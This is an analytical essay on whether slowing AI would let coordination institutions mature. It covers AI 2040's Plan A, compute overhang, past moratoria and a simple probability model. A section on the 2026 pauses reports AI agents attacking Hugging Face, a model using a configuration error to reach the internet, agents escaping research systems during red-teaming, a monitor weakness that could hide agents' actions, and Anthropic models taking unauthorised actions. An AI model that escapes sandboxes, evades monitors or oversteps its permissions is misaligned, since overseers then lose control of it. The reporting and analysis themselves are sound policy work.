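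Carlsmith made a related case for restraint in his 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*. He argued that slowing down could give people more time to use a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet to take over. Plan A's pause is meant to keep AI in that range for years.

The authors don't expect governments to follow the plan. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman reports the authors' individual estimates as 3 to 15 percent. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, which may explain some of the difference.

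Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the agreement would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, only 27 percent of such agreements would last twenty years in good order. Alexander gives this fragility as the main reason not to go more slowly, and notes that the last American-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The authors thus treat the agreement as something to use before it fails, whereas Premise 4 requires an agreement that becomes less likely to fail as it ages.

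### Agents multiply during the pause

The pause in Plan A stops AIs from becoming more capable but lets their number keep growing. Kokotajlo expects their population to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. At those rates, it would grow 32-fold or 1,024-fold from 2035 to 2040. IDC's forecast for the late 2020s implies a rate between these two. The number of agents would therefore grow about as fast during the decade of slowdown as in the years before it.

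Governments in the scenario do eventually limit growth because they fear its effects on stability. The rule quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* caps the total production of robots and compute at four times the previous year's. In 2032 the cap for the United States alone is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If each chip ran one agent, the country would have five times as many agents as IDC forecasts for the whole world in 2029.

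Broad diffusion adds owners as well as agents. It is meant to prevent one company or government from controlling all the best AIs, which is a serious danger. But it also creates the conditions for selection, since many firms would sell similar AIs and compete for customers. Kokotajlo compares these AIs to food products with regulated labels. Such labels would partly remedy the problem by letting buyers and insurers avoid agents trained to cut corners.

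The agents would still be easier to recall than this growth suggests. Nearly all of them would run in licensed data centres, with connections so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. Other companies' AIs would monitor them. The paper also advises against publishing the best models' parameters. The two governments together might therefore still be able to recall the agents.

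Plan A would make the spread of agents easier to reverse technically but much harder to reverse economically and politically. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and most people live on a "citizen's dividend" that governments tie to the production of compute. Alexander gives its value as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A politician who proposed switching off half the agents might have to tell every voter that their income would fall by half.

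For this reason, the institutions would have to be good from the start. Plan A includes verification, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for governments to decide what to permit or prohibit. Short of destroying each other's compute, they have no agreed way to settle a dispute. On the scale of institutional maturity, the plan would provide working verification and a drastic form of enforcement, but little means of agreeing on rules. If a government objected to rival firms dropping human review, it could see them doing it but would have to improvise a way to stop them.

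### Compute overhang

A *compute overhang* is computing power that builds up during a slowdown and makes progress faster after the slowdown ends. Plan A would create a very large one because it slows algorithmic progress but lets companies build data centres throughout the 2030s.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from the scenario's own figures that total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so it makes the explosion about 5² = 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 5⁴ = 625 times faster.

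| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours |

The last row depends heavily on the estimate of five. If ten times as much compute only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would take about 23 days, which is still too little time for a government to respond well. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a cheat could adopt them all at once.

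How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without the deal. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the risk. If the risk were 10 percent, partly because scarce compute would have prevented an explosion, the overhang could raise it substantially.

One proposal is *mutually assured compute destruction*. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. If the deal collapsed, China could try to seize the American sites, and the Americans would destroy their own chips to stop China from taking them. Kokotajlo hopes that a collapse would cost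 a great deal of money but kill few people, and leave both sides with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

Destroying the chips built since the deal would also be the largest recall of agents anyone has proposed, but it would stop inspected agents as well as reckless ones. If total compute had grown 100-fold since the deal, those chips would make up 99 percent of it, and destroying them would stop about 99 percent of agents, assuming every chip ran the same number.

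Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter countries from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy in the scenario. A Chinese government unsure how dangerous superintelligence was might well join the race instead.

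As a possible fix, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone checked it. Friedman worries about false alarms even with people in charge, because each side would own valuable property that it might lose unless it acted first.

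Davidson would rather begin by capping hardware and letting algorithms improve slowly. One drawback is that a cap favours smaller, more efficient models that reason in a form people can't follow, and these are probably less safe than very large models whose reasoning people can read. Another is that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. He still leans towards the cap because it is easier to undo. Governments could allow more chips later, but after a hundredfold increase they would struggle to destroy the extra ones.

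The institutional argument gives another reason to cap hardware that Davidson doesn't mention, which is that fewer chips can run fewer agents. The cap would not be enough by itself, because agents could come to need less compute. If the compute each agent needed halved every year, a fixed stock of chips could run 32 times as many agents after five years. But if the stock also doubled every year, it could run 1,024 times as many.

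### Plan S and the draft treaty

The scenario also describes a full halt, called *Plan S*. In the version that Kokotajlo discusses, nobody may create new AI models, but companies may keep running existing ones and build data centres to serve them. According to the scenario, the best versions stop progress for several years while governments work out a safe way to continue, and then let it resume.

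*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's comparison of two plans. Plan S is better if the deal is stable and if more capable AIs would help little with safety or add too much risk. Plan A is better if the deal is unstable and more capable AIs would be helpful and safe. The group prefers Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S might collapse within about a decade, but it also told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be the better one.

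Plan S would freeze the technology without restricting the copying of agents. Its one clear advantage for institutions is that inspectors would face agents no more capable than those they had already studied, so a detection method that worked in the first year would probably work in the tenth. But because copying would continue, the freeze would also give unwanted traits more time to spread.

The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the same gap. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in training, ban dangerous AI research, and track chips to verify both rules. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous progress while people keep access to current AI applications. This is sensible if the danger is superintelligence, but it leaves most of the problem in place if the danger is competition among agents. However,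 inspectors who could already track chips and check their use would need only one more rule to limit how many agents ran on them.

In the discussion of the scenario, one reader proposed a plan between Plan A and Plan S, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms progress. The reader thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Of the proposals discussed here, this one and Davidson's cap on hardware would do the most to delay the spread of agents, although neither was intended for that purpose.

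### Whether governments would agree

Some critics think Plan A shouldn't begin with a treaty between the United States and China, whose governments distrust each other. The plan does so because it assumes that the United States can't regulate AI until China does the same. That assumption may be wrong, since leaders in both countries have reasons to fear what AI will do to their power at home. A deal with no basis in domestic law might not survive a change of president, and a president who negotiated it from the top down could use it to gain control over companies and citizens.

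Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with much of this. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and turn to something like Plan A if China then races ahead. To address the danger of concentrated power, he suggests that a congressional committee or the Supreme Court should oversee the president's decisions about AI.

He also believes that slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress, because Chinese companies copy American ideas, train on the outputs of American models and probably benefit from spying. If he is right, a country that acts alone loses less of its lead than Bostrom's argument about competing states would suggest. But this reasoning applies only to the development of new abilities. If the United States limited the number of its agents, Chinese firms could still run more of theirs without American research. Domestic rules on agents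 therefore need an international agreement sooner than domestic rules on training do.

Friedman goes further, arguing that two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no deal that both accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can't solve this, because checking whether a country keeps an agreement doesn't give it a reason to want one.

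He adds that in the plan, each country has the other's strengths. The United States can direct private industry quickly, although in reality Congress, the courts and the states can all obstruct a president. China is open to independent auditors, although in reality the Communist Party guards its secrets closely. The scenario also allows only about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement, and much of the verification technology does not yet exist.

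Alexander has a fair answer to the charge that no government would sign today. China is behind, so it might welcome an enforced tie, and the American president in the scenario has just seen several frightening incidents. Alexander presents Plan A as something to have ready when a crisis changes what is politically possible. This is a weaker answer to Friedman's point about the bargain, and Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan, shares Friedman's concern. By 2040 the plan would give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, compared with a ratio of ten to one in America's favor before the deal. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would have a much better chance of winning the race.

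Friedman prefers to build agreements in layers, starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers, and limited visits to civilian data centres. Each step would require less of the parties, and a failure would do less harm. This approach is closer to how the institutions in the historical table developed, and it is probably more feasible. But it is also slow, so it would need its own slowdown, such as a domestic cap on agents or chips, to give it enough time. It is hard to see how governments that can't yet agree on inspections could trust one another to keep such a cap.

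### Algorithms that spread anyway

Every plan that relies on compute faces the objection that knowledge is harder to contain than chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a much more efficient way to build AI, and that a small group could then build superintelligence on modest hardware despite any rules on large data centres. The reader wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons, with security clearances and criminal penalties. Plan A instead requires companies to publish.

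Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and that restrictions on speech are generally harmful, though he was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. Transparency may also slow research, because companies that must publish their discoveries earn less from them. Another participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress comes from methods that work only with large amounts of compute. A third pointed out that secrecy would not stabilise the deal. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it secretly.

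*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* also expects secret projects to be slow, and estimates that one would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo adds that people can't consistently fear both slow and fast secret projects. He argues that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more compute could reach it in months, which makes the present race even more alarming. If compute is what limits progress, a small hidden cluster is not much of a threat.

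This is a good answer about superintelligence, but not about the spread of agents, because they take far less compute to run than to train. Plan A does account for cheaper hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. But a chip that can't train a model may still run one, so a rule meant to slow the spread of agents would have to cover running them too.

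## Whether delay produces stronger institutions

Suppose governments agreed to a slowdown that held back the spread of agents, such as a cap on how many could run in each data centre. Premise 4 would still be false if nobody built coordination institutions while the cap was in force. This premise is the least examined step of the argument. Supporters of delay usually assume that time helps, and critics more often object to what would be lost by delaying or doubt that governments would agree to it.

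### What time can do

Engineers could use a delay to finish verification tools. One sign of progress would be inspectors finding more of the agents that another team hides in a data centre in a yearly exercise. Officials could learn how agents behave and revise their draft rules in response. Negotiators could settle disputes that a hurried text would leave open. Coalitions could also form, for instance among insurers and small states that want to deal only with inspected agents. Members turning uninspected agents away would show that such a coalition had formed.

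Conferences and new institutes prove little by themselves, because governments can keep producing them for years without changing which agents earn the most. Delay has worked if institutions are more mature when agents spread widely than they would have been without the delay.

Delay can also weaken institutions. Urgency fades after a scare, and in quiet years officials may postpone deadlines and cut inspectors' budgets. Companies that would lose money under a rule have longer to organise against it and may win broader exemptions with each draft. Relations between the main powers may worsen for reasons unrelated to AI, leaving a nearly finished treaty with no chance of ratification.

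Officials may also write rules for advanced AI before it exists, when they can't know much about it. AI Impacts lists this among the objections to slowing AI. The objection is strongest against a very early halt, since inspectors who had never seen rival firms' agents compete in large numbers would have to guess what to look for. A halt that began with a few million agents at work would give inspectors something to study, but would leave more agents to recall if things went wrong. The same list includes a similar argument about safety research, that it may be best to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop.

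### Five earlier delays

Governments and scientists have held back other technologies while they worked on rules. The table compares five cases.

| Case | What stopped | When | What people built meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Safety levels, weakened bacteria, a review committee | Work resumed with precautions; US guidelines in June 1976 |
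| Nuclear tests | American, British and Soviet tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | Much of a draft treaty, research on detection | Soviet tests resumed; partial ban in 1963 |
| Gain-of-function research | US government funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | A risk study and a review process | Funding resumed under review |
| Heritable genome editing | No agreed worldwide halt | Calls since 2015 | National bans, non-binding advice | Unresolved |
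| Seabed mining | Commercial mining in international waters has not begun | Since the treaty of 1982 | Rules for exploration only | Unresolved; an American permit decision is pending |

Recombinant DNA is the usual example of a successful pause. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No law required scientists to comply, but they seem to have done so.

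About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the halt with graded precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, and they continued to rule out the most dangerous work. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had such a strain, and a team in Alabama spent much of the next year engineering one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence suggested the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

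Several of the helpful mechanisms were at work here. Scientists built a new safety tool, and officials adjusted the rules as they learned. The people under the halt also wanted it to end, and agreeing on precautions was the quickest way to do that. But the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. During the same years, the Soviet Union secretly began a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone similar work.

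The pause in gain-of-function funding did less to strengthen institutions. The US government announced it in October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories. It covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals through the air, and it initially affected about 20 projects. An advisory board took 19 months to make its recommendations, with the help of a risk study of more than 1,000 pages, and the government took another 19 months to act on them.

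The resulting review process covered only research funded by the US health department, and it examined only a handful of projects. In May 2025, a new president ordered another halt to such research and told officials to write a new policy. The first pause did lead to a rule, but that rule is weak evidence of a mature institution, because two administrations later the government felt it had to replace it.

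### A halt that broke down before the treaty

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban on 31 October 1958, and within days all three had stopped testing. The halt lasted almost three years, though no treaty required it. Negotiators agreed on much of a draft treaty, and the United States began Project Vela, which researched how to detect nuclear explosions and paid for a worldwide network of seismographs.

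At first, better knowledge made agreement harder. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that about 170 land stations and some ships could detect fairly small nuclear explosions. New American data soon suggested that small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. A physicist calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. American negotiators concluded that they needed inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government regarded as cover for spying.

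The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it had clearly prepared while the halt was still in force. More tests took place worldwide in 1962 than in any other year.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In July 1963, they finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space in less than two weeks. Each could detect such tests without entering the others' territory. Underground testing continued for decades, and France and China did not sign.

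It is hard to say how much the moratorium, which had ended almost two years earlier, contributed. The missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout may have mattered more. But negotiators could hardly have finished so quickly without years of earlier work, which had shown them what they could and could not verify. A comparable agreement on AI agents might cover large data centres and leave out smaller machines. If the history of testing is a guide, much of the activity would then move to the smaller machines.

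### Waiting without finishing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit. Scientists began to call for restraint in 2015. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years so that governments could agree on a framework, but governments never adopted the moratorium.

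Even so, many countries forbid the practice, and China imprisoned He and later made it a crime. The US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications since December 2015. The World Health Organization published nonbinding recommendations in 2021. In 2025, some companies were raising money for research towards edited babies, and three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

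AI Impacts cites human genetic modification as a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This is good evidence that restraint does not always need a treaty. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because an edited child would take twenty years to give a country any advantage, while an agent can start earning money for its owner within days.

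Seabed mining shows that time alone does not always produce rules. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an International Seabed Authority to manage minerals under the international seabed. The authority has issued rules for exploration. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), it has been working on rules for actual mining since 2014. In 2021, the island state of Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the authority two years to finish those rules, and the authority missed the deadline.

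Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that delegates had made progress on protecting whistleblowers and on determining when a state really controls the mining company it sponsors. They had still not settled how to price environmental damage, how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land, or which standards must accompany the rules.

Members also disagree about whether anyone should mine the seabed. By the end of the July meetings, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more. Many of them may want strong rules, but they have less reason to finish them quickly, because the authority is unlikely to approve a mine while the rules are unfinished. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the missing rules. If they explore less, they will collect less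 of the evidence that the 46 countries are waiting for.

The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the authority, applied instead to the US government in 2025 for permission to mine. The United States never joined the convention. According to Mongabay (2026), it issues permits under a 1980 law whose legality under international law is disputed, and the company has applied for many of the areas its subsidiaries' contracts cover. In July 2026, the United States told the authority that it had not approved any application.

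A month later, The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) announced that the proposed mining area had grown from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. It listed the remaining steps as certification, an environmental review with public comment, and a final decision. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. Since all of these steps still remained in August, that decision may be only the certification.

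The unfinished international regime may still deter some companies. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes growing legal risks for companies that mine under American authority. But a veteran delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining might now begin without agreed international rules, which would have been inconceivable a few years ago.

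An AI slowdown could go the same way if it ended only when the rules were complete. People who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to keep the rules unfinished, and impatient companies would have a reason to find a government outside the agreement.

### The pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses were much shorter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume once that work met new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold too, and restarted it on 28 August.

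During this time OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within another 30 minutes. If it works as intended, this would be much faster than in July, when OpenAI needed nine days to identify its own agents and begin to contain them.

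Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever OpenAI monitors. Experts estimate that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost another $4 million to $15 million (Fortune, 2026).

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access, and resumed training on 1 October.

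Outsiders have only partly checked these improvements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

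Anthropic also paused some of its AI training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in a third party's test environment left them connected to the internet. Another model took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic is the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

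Neither company's pause led to a rule that binds its rivals, and the White House accord is voluntary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that companies should have to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it, but it offers only early guidelines. By November, OpenAI required a safety review at each stage of development and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions.

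A company can also withdraw its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by the technology site tbreak, described OpenAI's August announcement as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' promises are enough without government supervision.

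The pauses show that a company can build safeguards within weeks when it knows what went wrong and can give orders to its own staff. They are much weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires rivals to accept a common rule. tbreak points out that the August pause covered training and did not stop OpenAI from serving customers, so customers' agents could keep multiplying. The cost of monitoring also gives rivals a reason to refuse a common rule. If every agent needed the same computing power apart from monitoring, 100 monitored agents would cost as much to run as 120 unmonitored ones.

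### How far the cases can be trusted

Three of the five earlier delays were followed by new rules that bound the main parties at the time, which is weak evidence that delay helps. If such rules appeared in half of all cases with or without a delay, at least three of five delays would still be followed by them half the time. The sample is also biased, since people remember Asilomar partly because it ended well and forget pauses that produced nothing.

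Nobody knows what would have happened without the delays, either. NIH might have written guidelines for recombinant DNA even if nobody had stopped work, and the Cuban missile crisis might have led to a test ban without a moratorium. A better test would compare similar countries or industries, only some of which paused, but there are too few cases for a fair comparison.

The successes also involved few decision-makers. Three governments conducted the test ban talks. In American biology, one agency funded so much of the research that it could bind most laboratories to its guidelines. The seabed authority, by contrast, has 172 member states. Having so few parties may have made agreement possible in the successful cases, even without a pause.

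On this evidence, slowing the training of the most advanced models looks more promising than slowing the spread of agents, because only a few companies train such models, while agents may have millions of owners. But most of those owners will need to rent computing power from a much smaller number of data centres. Governments could make access to those data centres conditional on obeying the rules, as NIH did with its grants.

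### Declining institutions

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, disputes premise 4 more directly than most critics do. He argues that the people who want to buy time to prevent extinction have never explained why going slower would lead to better decisions. He thinks American government has become less competent over the decades, and that the Eisenhower administration would have handled a new technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If the decline continues, a delay of five or ten years would leave the decision to less competent officials.

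He believes institutions go through cycles, with short bursts of improvement and long periods of decay. But nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or when institutions will next improve, so an arbitrary delay could as easily move AI's arrival into a worse period as into a better one.

This is a strong objection to delay with no plan for using the time, but a weaker one if governments use the delay to build a particular inspectorate, because a specialised body can improve while government as a whole gets worse. Suppose that without a delay there is a 10 percent chance that a working inspectorate exists when it is needed, and a 60 percent chance that governments would use it well, so the chance of both is 6 percent. Suppose also that a five-year delay lowers the chance of good use to 50 percent. If nobody builds anything in that time, the chance of both falls to 5 percent. If the delay raises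 the chance of a working inspectorate to 40 percent, the chance of both rises to 20 percent.

In this example, delay is worthwhile for institutions if it raises the chance of a working inspectorate from 10 percent to more than 12 percent. The figures are invented, and Landau-Taylor could reply that governments in decline fail to build inspectorates too. The European Union's postponement of its AI rules partly supports that reply. The long effort to agree on seabed rules supports it less, because the main obstacle there is a disagreement about mining rather than incompetence.

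He also predicts that a US government convinced of AI's importance would take over the research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology in the past hundred years. Nuclear physics fits this pattern, but recombinant DNA does not, since the government responded to scientists' warnings with safety guidelines. The response to the incidents of 2026 has so far been a voluntary accord and talks with China. If the government did take over, fewer domestic owners of agents would need to coordinate, but the armed forces would have even more reason than companies to reject limits that their rivals might evade.

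Calls for delay may also backfire before any delay begins. Landau-Taylor recounts how warnings about powerful AI helped DeepMind find its first investors and inspired the founders of OpenAI. Governments might also treat such warnings as a reason to race. This danger applies mainly to warnings that AI will give its owner enormous power. A campaign about agents that cut corners for thousands of competing firms gives a government less reason to want more agents.

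Landau-Taylor's alternative is to improve institutions generally, with regulators who understand their fields, honest universities and companies led by engineers. These reforms would be valuable whatever happens with AI, but they usually take many years, so anyone who expects them to succeed has a reason to want more time. He avoids this conclusion because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. That doubt matters less for competition among ordinary AI agents, which firms already use.

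A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, agreed with parts of the essay but expected dangerous AI to cause many smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Slower development would leave more time to respond to each accident and correct mistakes. The 2026 pauses fit this description, since the companies repaired weaknesses that accidents had revealed. A LessWrong reader answered Landau-Taylor's complaint that the movement has no agreed policy by doubting that a single coherent plan is possible, or even desirable, amid so much uncertainty. That is a fair defence of a movement, but it doesn't extend to a treaty body, whose members must agree on at least one rule.

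### AI as an aid to coordination

If AI can help people negotiate and verify agreements, slowing AI might also slow the development of institutions. Premise 4 could then fail even if governments used the delay diligently, because they would be working with worse tools.

There is some evidence that AI can help institutions with oversight and negotiation. OpenAI's agents found ways out of its research systems that its staff had not known about, and other AI systems now do much of the company's monitoring. Inspectors could use similar agents to search data centres for unlicensed copies of AI systems. Negotiators could use AI to compare thousands of possible compromises, or to estimate how a rule would affect each country.

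Assadi suggests a more ambitious use, in which AI systems enforce agreements. A government can't bind its successors to a promise, because leaders die or lose office and their replacements may want something else. An AI system would not age. It could keep a detailed record of what the parties wanted, and they could reset it to an earlier state if its goals began to drift. This might solve part of the commitment problem that weakens treaties between rivals. But it would also make mistakes in the original agreement harder to correct, and it depends on AI that people can trust with enforcement.

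How much AI would speed up the building of institutions depends on what is slowing it down. Suppose a treaty takes ten years, four for technical work and six for persuading governments to accept the result. AI that did the technical work ten times faster would save 3.6 years, and the treaty would still take 6.4. In the test ban talks, the Americans and Soviets knew they disagreed about inspections on Soviet soil. Better drafting would not have changed that, but better detection of nuclear tests might have, because it would have reduced the number of inspections the Americans thought they needed.

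A government must also trust the tools. Chinese and American officials would have little reason to accept a verdict from the other country's AI system if they could not examine it. Each side could run its own system, as the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own detectors after the 1963 test ban, but only if both can collect the evidence independently.

This objection is much stronger against a full halt such as Plan S than against a cap on the number of agents. A halt to training would deny inspectors any help that requires more capable models, whereas a cap could exempt the relatively few agents that inspectors and negotiators need. Slowing the spread of agents while improving verification tools would therefore avoid most of the objection.

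### When delay has helped

In the successful cases, the people whose work was halted had a reason to want the rules finished. Biologists wanted to return to their experiments, and OpenAI wanted to return to training. If a rule let the number of agents grow only as fast as inspectors could trace them, owners who wanted more agents would also have a reason to cooperate with the inspectors. Many of the countries writing the seabed mining rules have less reason to finish them, because they would be content if mining never began.

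Engineers also had definite tasks, and others could see whether they had succeeded in breeding a safer bacterium, detecting a distant explosion or closing a gap in a company's network. An order to build an inspectorate that could quickly trace agents to their owners would give officials a similarly definite task, but a general instruction to prepare for advanced AI would not.

Rules lasted longest where the parties could check compliance with tools they already had, as with atmospheric nuclear tests. They spread most easily where one body controlled something everyone needed, such as research grants. Control over chips and data centres could help spread AI rules in the same way, but only if the United States and China both wanted those rules.

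## Weighing the gain from delay against its costs

Premise 5 is that the gain from stronger institutions exceeds the costs of the slowdown. Nobody can measure either precisely, but a simple model can show how much a delay of a given length might achieve and which assumptions matter most.

### Two clocks

Coordination institutions are ready when verification works. In a simple model, their becoming ready and the proliferation of AI agents are independent one-time events, each happening at an unpredictable time. If the first has a constant rate of a per year and the second a constant rate of b, the average waiting times are 1/a and 1/b years, and institutions are ready first with probability a/(a + b).

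The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose institutions take 15 years on average to mature, slightly less time than the chemical weapons talks took to produce inspections, and agents take 3 years to proliferate. Then a is 1/15, b is 1/3, and the probability that institutions come first is one in six, or about 17 percent.

Suppose governments halt the spread of agents for d years while work on institutions continues at its usual pace. The institutions become ready during the halt with probability 1 − e^(−ad). If they don't, the race resumes with its original odds. A two-year halt raises the chance that institutions come first to 27 percent, and a ten-year halt raises it to 57 percent.

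A constant rate oddly implies that ten years of negotiation bring an institution no closer to completion. Real institutions pass through stages. Most international institutions for AI are still at the stage of talks, so they need agreed rules, then rules in force, then working verification. If each stage takes 5 years on average, the average total is still 15 years. But an institution now has a 3/8 chance of completing each successive stage before agents proliferate, so its chance of completing all three in time is (3/8)³, or about 5 percent.

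| Model | No halt | Two-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions need one step | 17% | 27% | 57% |
| Institutions need three stages | 5% | 10% | 47% |

With three stages, a two-year halt gains about 5 percentage points instead of 10, but a ten-year halt gains about 40 points in both models. In the three-stage model, the first year of a halt adds 2 points and the eighth adds 5, because the early years go mostly to agreements that do nothing until someone can verify them. The extra year or two that Amodei asked for would therefore come when each year of delay adds the least.

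These gains depend on the slowdown holding back agents but not institutions. If it halves both rates, the probability is (a/2)/(a/2 + b/2), the same as before. This could happen if governments act only after agents have caused visible harm, because a slowdown would then delay both the harm and the response. If the slowdown halves the rate for agents and cuts the rate for institutions by a quarter, the probability in the one-step model rises only from 17 to 23 percent.

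By the same formula, building institutions twice as fast, with no slowdown, would raise the chance to 29 percent, slightly more than a two-year halt would. It would also avoid delaying new medicines. Governments should therefore fund inspectors and verification research before slowing AI, although money may do little to shorten the years it takes to persuade reluctant states.

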